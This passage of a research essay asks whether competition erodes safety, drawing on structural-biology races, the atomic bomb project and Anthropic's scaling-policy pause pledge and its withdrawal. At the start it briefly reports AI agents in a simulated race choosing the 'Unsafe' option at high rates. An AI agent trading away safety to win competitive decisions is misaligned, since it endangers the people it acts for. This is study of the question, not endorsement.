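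They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The 2013 model usually predicts that danger rises steadily as teams join, which did not happen here. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a rough test.

We can learn very little from these results about the companies that make the models. The results would matter more if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions for them. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions might then affect care as much as pressure from rivals.

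### Finding the proteins that attract rivals

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether professional scientists, with their careers at stake, do worse work when they fear that somebody else will publish first. They chose structural biology because its projects are unusually easy to compare. To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows a crystal of it, fires X-rays at the crystal and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal and the model tends to give a more accurate structure, but it also gives a rival more time to finish.

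Scientists who finish second lose some recognition, but far from all of it. Hill and Stein measured this penalty in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, second-place projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations.

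The data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their structures. Hill and Stein kept 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They could not observe how worried each team had been about rivals, so they estimated how attractive each protein would have looked beforehand. They predicted how often other researchers would cite the structure in its first three years, using details scientists already knew, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the protein's potential.

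They counted a project as a race if two teams had worked on nearly identical proteins at the same time and the slower team had already deposited its structure when the faster team's became public. They measured speed by the time between the X-ray session and the deposit. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can take the longest, so they are more cautious about their results on speed than those on quality.

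Quality was easier to measure because the archive's software checks how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles. Hill and Stein combined these three scores into one index. Since the archive calculates or verifies the scores itself, scientists cannot inflate them the way a company can exaggerate its own safety testing.

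### How much quality fell

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6 percent of low-potential projects ended up in a race, compared with about 10 percent of high-potential ones. A structure typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were also lower in quality, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure is worse than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

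To check whether high-potential proteins were just harder to solve, Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, and the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at human proteins, which attract more rivals because they matter for medicine. These are slightly simpler than other proteins on average, but teams solved them faster and less accurately.

Careless scientists might also be drawn to famous problems, so Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same researcher. The gap in quality was still about half a standard deviation, though the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the project rather than the kind of researcher who chooses it. This fits the weak version of the claim about competition well, since the same people took less care when they had more reason to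 fear a rival. It also gives the strong version some support, because scientists' own standards did not keep quality constant.

But quality still varied a great deal among projects of similar potential. Some of this variation comes from luck with crystals, and Hill and Stein did not try to measure how much comes from differences in scientists' conscientiousness.

### Groups with less to gain from being first

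About a fifth of the structures came from structural genomics groups, large projects that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible and were funded in the United States by the National Institutes of Health. Their task was to fill gaps in the archive for others to use. Only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent of other teams' structures, so they had much less to lose if a rival published first.

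Ordinary labs finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, while structural genomics groups took nearly two months longer on the high-potential ones. Both did work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary labs and by about 0.26 in structural genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

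They think this estimate is probably too low. If quality fell in the structural genomics groups only because important proteins are harder to solve, 0.4 is right. But these groups did publish some papers, and if they also felt some pressure to be first, competition caused part of their decline in quality too.

Speed alone did not indicate carelessness. Structural genomics groups deposited their structures faster than ordinary labs at every level of potential, by more than a year on average, largely because they often did not write a paper first. Unlike these groups, ordinary labs hurried most over the proteins with the highest potential.

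The comparison is weak evidence against the strong version, because the teams had different incentives. They worked in the same field with the same methods, but a structural genomics researcher who came second lost little. In the terms of the 2013 model, the structural genomics groups had low enmity because of how their funders paid and judged them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about changing the incentives than about changing the people. People who cared less about credit may also have chosen to work in those groups, and these data don't allow us to separate the effects of their character and their circumstances.

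The case shows that an organisation can work alongside a race for years without rushing, provided somebody funds it. The American programme behind many of these groups cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015. A frontier lab depends on investors and customers who can move to a rival, so it could work this way only with a funder who did not need it to win. These groups also did not stop ordinary labs from rushing.

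### Asking scientists about a rival

None of these comparisons assigned competition at random, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others read that probably nobody was. On average, those who expected a rival said they would submit a paper after 11 months, and the others said 17. Those who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer of the six kinds of check listed, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing the code, and scored 3.4 percent lower on this measure.

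Unlike the laboratory race, this survey compares competition with something close to no competition, but it relies on what people said they would do. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists answered in full, and few scientists like to admit that they would skip a check. A larger survey in other fields gave similar results, with shorter timelines in every field and fewer checks in nearly all.

In their answers, the scientists cut their time by a third but kept almost all the items on the checklist. If AI companies react the same way, a race could reduce the time they spend on each safety test while barely changing the list of tests they complete.

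The damage in structural biology was mostly reparable. Later teams solved many of the same proteins again and closed about three quarters of the gap in quality, although the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can also correct many faults after release, but nobody can undo a catastrophe, and the biologists never faced that risk.

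### A norm that stopped races early

In the early days of structural biology, scientists had an informal way of avoiding these races. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, often in print, and others would usually leave that scientist to work out the structure. Teams could still compete to grow a crystal, which was the uncertain part, but the winner could then take as long as needed to work out the structure carefully. In Hill and Stein's model, ending the race once a team has a crystal removes the reason to rush.

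As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, scientists could no longer enforce the norm, and they became secretive about what they were working on. Hill and Stein don't measure whether quality was higher while the norm held, so its effect on care is uncertain. But its history suggests that competitors can restrain themselves without a law when there are few of them and they can see what the others are doing. AI has few leading companies, but it lacks an equivalent of the crystal, a clear early milestone after which rivals could agree to leave the rest of the work to one team.

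## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

A structural biologist who finishes second loses some recognition, but the physicists who built the first atomic bombs feared that finishing second would leave Adolf Hitler as the only ruler with a weapon that could destroy a city. If competition ever leaves people without a choice, it should have done so here. Five countries looked into building a bomb during the Second World War, so we can also compare how their governments responded to the same physics.

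### From secrecy to racing

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that a chain of neutron reactions might power a bomb, and had kept the idea secret. After Hahn's discovery, he first asked other physicists to stop publishing. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi in New York in March 1939 to discuss whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but accepted the majority's decision not to. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April German officials were holding a secret meeting on fission.

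One team was enough to break the agreement. Szilard then helped bring the idea of a bomb to President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The émigrés reasoned that German physicists could see the same possibilities. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the best defence was to threaten to use another.

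The American government was slow to act on the threat. It spent about $15 million on the programme in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the committee in charge, received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed the government to act. Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war.

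Ord thinks individuals like these may have moved the date of the first bomb by a year or more. He admits that his list is subjective and favours people whose influence was easy to see. But the delay under Briggs is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices, since the fear of a German bomb existed from the start.

### The German programme

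Germany could have afforded a bomb project. It spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. German physicists were also ahead for a while. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

Two months later Hitler decided against a large programme. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl give the reasons in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and raw materials elsewhere. Research continued on a small scale, but the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

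Writers still disagree about whether the German physicists wanted a bomb. In *War on Heisenberg*, published in the London Review of Books, Max Perutz takes their secretly recorded comments on Hiroshima as evidence that they were reluctant. He adds that Werner Heisenberg, their leading scientist, apparently thought a bomb couldn't feasibly be built. If so, Heisenberg had a reason not to pursue one even without a moral objection.

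Two governments fighting the same war made opposite decisions within a year of each other. Their incentives differed somewhat, because Germany had fewer resources and knew little about the American effort. Ord thinks Hitler's government would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known more.

The Allies were just as badly informed. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), the British knew by the summer of 1942 that Norwegian heavy water, a material for reactors, was going to a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and says that the British did not share it. The evidence was weak, since a serious bomb project could also have started in a laboratory. Preston (2017) finds that the Allies could not rule out a German bomb until shortly before Germany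 surrendered in May 1945.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got with an atomic bomb. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), says the mission's findings convinced Groves in late November or early December 1944 that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Groves then tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working.

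### Who left and who stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. The *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat stayed for another nine months. He asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

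Rotblat may have wanted to leave at a time when his superiors also wanted him to go. Wellerstein reports an argument by another biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists on the project, and removing everyone who was not British from their team would have made it easier to settle. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and his wife was trapped in Poland.

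Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the schedule. At its peak the project employed about one in a thousand Americans, and hardly anyone else seems to have left for the same reason. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms, and that those who did stayed mostly because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. These are only his impressions, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his own reasons with anyone before he left.

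Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would require, and they proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. A panel that included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

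In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Belfield (2022) notes in *Are you really in a race?* that the petition never reached Truman. Neither the report nor the petition asked the government to stop building bombs. The scientists' failure shows how little influence they had over the bomb's use, but it doesn't show whether a president could have ended the project if he had wanted to.

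### Why the project went on

By December 1944 Groves knew that Germany was not in the race, but Los Alamos worked faster than ever to have a bomb ready. Competition with Germany explains why the United States started the project, but the work should have slowed down at that point if nothing else had been driving it.

One explanation is momentum. Asterisk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* argues that nobody separately decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the decision to build the bombs had made their use inevitable. Money already spent and careers already committed probably did make it harder to stop. But "inevitable" is too strong, since the same scientists abandoned another weapon. In 1943 they worked on poisoning food supplies with radioactive material because they feared the Germans might do it first, and they gave up when further analysis made such a German attack look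 unlikely. That work was theoretical and cheap, so it had much less momentum.

The war with Japan was a reason to keep building the bomb, even without the project's momentum. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb would help win the war sooner and save American lives. The war with Japan is enough to explain why work continued until August 1945, but not why it continued after Japan surrendered.

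The same memorandum also gives the longer-term reason that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. That fits what Rotblat remembered hearing a year earlier, though he published the story only in 1985 and Wellerstein finds it almost too perfect. The Soviet Union was hardly racing at the time, with about 20 scientists in its programme in 1943. American officials were preparing for a rival they expected to have, an example of what Allan Dafoe calls vicarious selection.

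Most plausibly, the war with Japan was the main reason for continuing the bomb project in 1945 and the Soviet Union replaced it afterwards, while the project's momentum meant that nobody had to argue for either. This gives the strong version some support, because when one rival dropped out, another was available to justify the same work, so a scientist who had joined only because of Germany could leave without changing anything.

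### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the race, the physicists took at least one danger very seriously. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. He wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. In the 2013 race model, Compton's enmity towards Nazi Germany would be below 1, since he preferred its victory to a disaster.

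The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences lists a fuller version of the calculations by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dated April 1946, nine months after the first bomb test. The reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The main fuel would be nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. But hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation.

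They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air for this to matter. In that much air, the escaping light would also take more energy from the electrons, cooling the air further. The three physicists still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and nobody had measured the key reactions properly. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was more confident. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites his recollection that physicists knew before the first test that ignition was impossible.

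Ord gives the team credit for checking but doubts they checked well enough. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares the calculation with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little harsh, since the designers of Castle Bravo were making a best estimate, whereas Teller's group chose pessimistic assumptions. But pessimistic assumptions don't protect against a reaction nobody has thought of. Ord suggests that a second team could have done the calculation independently, or a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

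The calculation took a few theorists a short time and does not seem to have delayed the bomb. It shows that people in a desperate race will take precautions that require little time or effort, which is compatible with both versions of the claim about competition. External review would have been a greater burden because it meant telling more people about the project, and the Americans went without it. Nobody can know whether they would have accepted a year's delay, because they quickly got the answer they wanted.

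### Four years with the only bomb

From August 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. It kept expanding its arsenal, although its lead looked decisive and should have allowed it to slow down. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

Most American officials thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the U.S. monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and precision industry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was nearly right, partly because the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos. The lead could have made it easier for the Americans to slow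 down, but it also made them less worried about an arms race and so less interested in an agreement to prevent one.

Some generals wanted to keep the American nuclear monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back mainly because the public was tired of war and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Europe. Officials who overestimated how long the monopoly would last also saw less reason to fight for it.

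### Two plans for international control

The United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer gave a plan to a committee headed by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The consultants thought that inspectors could not reliably catch a country that cheated. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan therefore proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still have nuclear power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages and could keep making them in the meantime.

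Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. Under the Baruch Plan, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining, the great powers would lose their veto over atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans could learn how much uranium the Soviets had and then withdraw, having given up very little.

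The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which would have required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months. The plan left each country to punish its own violators and kept the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

### Whether other choices could have succeeded

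Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any single cause would not have prevented it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. Any sequence of steps favoured one side, because only the Americans had the bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep it, and Joseph Stalin was committed to building one. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped. On this view, a more tactful negotiator than Baruch would have failed too.

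Historians disagree about how much depended on particular people. Some regard Baruch's plan as a hard bargain, others as propaganda that he expected Moscow to reject. Some think Roosevelt would have handled the matter differently if he had lived. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue instead that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

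In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to approach the Soviet Union. Ord believes that Bohr won Roosevelt over and that Churchill then blocked the plan. He adds that the plan would have had little downside, since Soviet spies already had the main secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, find that Bohr had almost no influence on Roosevelt, except to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

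The overdetermined failure is weaker evidence that competition overrides individual choices than it first appears, because Zaidi and Dafoe's list of changes that might have led to agreement includes changes in what leaders wanted. Agreement might have been possible with a Soviet leadership willing to accept second place, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945, and with leaders on both sides who worried much more about the long-run danger. Their argument shows that no small change would have been enough, but it doesn't show that any pair of leaders in the same position would have failed.

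The choices that mattered most may also have come earlier. Belfield thinks that without the wartime rush, the bomb might have arrived a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement would have been easier. This is speculative because nobody knows who would have built the first bomb or what Stalin's successors would have accepted. But it suggests that a few years' difference could change which agreements were possible.

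### Racing against a rival who is not racing

Belfield and Ruhl argue that the United States has twice rushed to build a weapon because it wrongly believed that a rival was rushing too. It built the atomic bomb for fear of a Nazi one, and it raced to build missiles in the 1950s for fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. In both cases, they argue, the main effect was that a dangerous weapon arrived sooner. They offer this as a warning to Americans who fear falling behind China in AI.

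Belfield's longer essay also describes a "bomber gap". Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. It made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. It ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Richard Nixon had already shut down the American one.

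These cases show that governments can race against rivals who are not racing, but they don't show how often this happens. A reader pointed out that Belfield's essay only briefly mentioned cases in which governments underestimated their rivals, and drew no lessons from them. The clearest such case is the American failure to expect a Soviet bomb as early as 1949. Belfield agreed that his cases were not a representative set and that he had relied mainly on two books. He meant the essay as a cautionary tale.

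Ruhl raised a different objection in the comments on the essay. He argued that racing was the right decision in 1942 because nobody could rule out a German bomb, and the consequences of wrongly doing so would have been terrible. Belfield and Ord largely accept this. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939.

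The argument is stronger for the years after officials learned the facts. Groves knew by the end of 1944 that there was no German bomb, and American officials knew by 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the United States did not slow down in either case.

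## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 and gave competition as one of its reasons. By contrast, no American official had said in advance what evidence would make the United States stop building atomic bombs, so continuing that work did not break a promise.

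### What Anthropic promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out to prevent AI models from directly causing catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Its models were then at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much help in making a biological weapon. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own.

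Anthropic said it would test its models every three months and whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, grew fourfold. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

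A footnote in the policy said that, to avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic would ignore other companies' language models when it judged how much danger its own models added, so another lab's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, which would be unlikely to include a commercial rival with poor safeguards. The policy gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

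When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it hoped the other frontier labs would adopt the same standard. Each lab would then have to solve its safety problems before building a more powerful model, so the desire to win would push companies to work on safety. Anthropic called this a "race to the top". It also hoped to inspire policymakers, and told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. It said the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

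Anthropic (2026) later said it had expected that the safeguards for the highest levels would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time models were that capable, everyone would see the danger and governments would help. The plan therefore always depended on others joining in, although the promise to pause was not conditional on their doing so.

### What changed in version 3.0

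Anthropic first relaxed its rule about rivals in October 2024, in a footnote to version 2.0 of the policy. It wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, kept this footnote and a requirement to pause training if security was not ready.

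Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the whole document on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the original.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Anthropic must have them before it continues | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone |
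| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic | Can help justify going ahead |
| Finances | Must allow for a pause | No such clause |
| Safety goals | Required safeguards for each level | A public Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of risk assessments | No general requirement | Compulsory for some Risk Reports |

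Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a major part of the argument is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. Anthropic must also say when it considers its models very risky in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

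Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out significant information. Version 3.0 defined a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own comments. This is a real addition to the 2023 policy, which largely left Anthropic to judge itself.

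The Roadmap is a weaker substitute for what Anthropic removed. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and one of the Roadmap's goals was to build an internal method that worked at least as well as all of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But it chose the goal partly because it thought it was achievable, and it assessed the result itself. The 2023 levels depended on how dangerous a model was, whether or not Anthropic could meet them in time.

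### The commitments about competitors

What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which describes three situations.

In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

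The second situation requires strong evidence that every competitor who has a highly capable model, or will soon develop one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay as needed until it does.

The last commitment applies when a competitor has a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

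Anthropic therefore promises to wait if it has something like a decisive lead, or if all its serious rivals are careful. It promises nothing in the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Even if each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of having contained the risk, the chance that all five had done so would be only 33 percent.

The second commitment resembles a lab's best strategy in the assurance game, where being careful is worthwhile if the other side is careful too. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 promise, it doesn't require a lab to act carefully before the others do, so if every lab made only this commitment, they could all be careful or all stay careless.

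Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

A less noticeable change affects when the promises apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the overall pace of progress. Steady progress does not count as a doubling, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI. Both promises to delay depend on this definition, so a lab whose AI already does much of its research might not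 be obliged to wait.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument was that the public's safety depends on what all developers do together. If one developer pauses and the others carry on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

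The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much good a careful lab does by staying in the race. In the five-team example from the 2013 race model, the risk of disaster is about 76 percent with one friendly team and four hostile ones. If the friendly team leaves, the risk falls to 75 percent, because the other four have one fewer competitor. Anthropic's presence therefore makes the world safer only if the company does something the model leaves out, such as publishing safety research or winning support for a law.

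Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with rivals. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic used the stricter safeguards anyway, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

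Competition may have made this problem worse, though. A company without rivals would also struggle to measure a model's danger, but it could wait for a trial to finish before building the next model.

Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Governments were acting slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

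### A broken promise or a badly designed one

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic had already considered the possibility that rivals would build dangerous models, and had decided that this would not excuse it from its commitment. It had also promised to keep enough money for a pause. Such a commitment is meant to bind a company later, when keeping it has become expensive. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and after admitting that it had managed the level 3 safeguards alone, at a reasonable cost. On this evidence, competition did not force the withdrawal. Anthropic's leaders predicted that competition would make the promise too costly and chose to withdraw it early, which is another case of vicarious selection.

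Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a fair complaint about the industry as a whole, but it is harder to apply to Anthropic, which says it has argued for rules. One company's support also might not have been enough to pass them.

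Defenders can reply that the old pledge was badly designed. Anthropic had described level 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, so it had promised to meet standards it had yet to write. It could have kept the pledge by writing easy standards, but says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and chose to admit the problem. If it had written strict standards, it might have had to pause for years over evidence that nobody else found convincing. Anthropic had also warned from the start that the policy was an early attempt, and the board could change it after consulting the trust.

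Both sides seem to be partly right. The pledge probably needed rewriting, because a duty to stop is of little use if nobody can tell when it applies. That flaw explains why Anthropic changed the tests, but it could have written clearer thresholds and still promised to pause alone when a model crossed them. Only the argument about rivals explains why it made pausing depend on them. Anthropic's right to change the policy also doesn't answer the complaint about broken trust, because rivals could not rely on a promise that Anthropic could withdraw whenever it became inconvenient.

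Anthropic has still delayed models voluntarily. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back a model called Mythos for four months. A month later, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026). The aim was to improve its safeguards, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied by then.

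Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic promised in 2023. Still, these delays are hard to reconcile with the strong version. They suggest that a leading lab can withstand a delay of weeks or months, but leave open whether it could withstand one of years.

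An earlier delay had a more discouraging result. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI's release started one anyway. Anthropic's restraint changed which company went first but seems to have given others little extra time. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, which went on to become one of the leading labs.

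### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it updated its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must meet four conditions:

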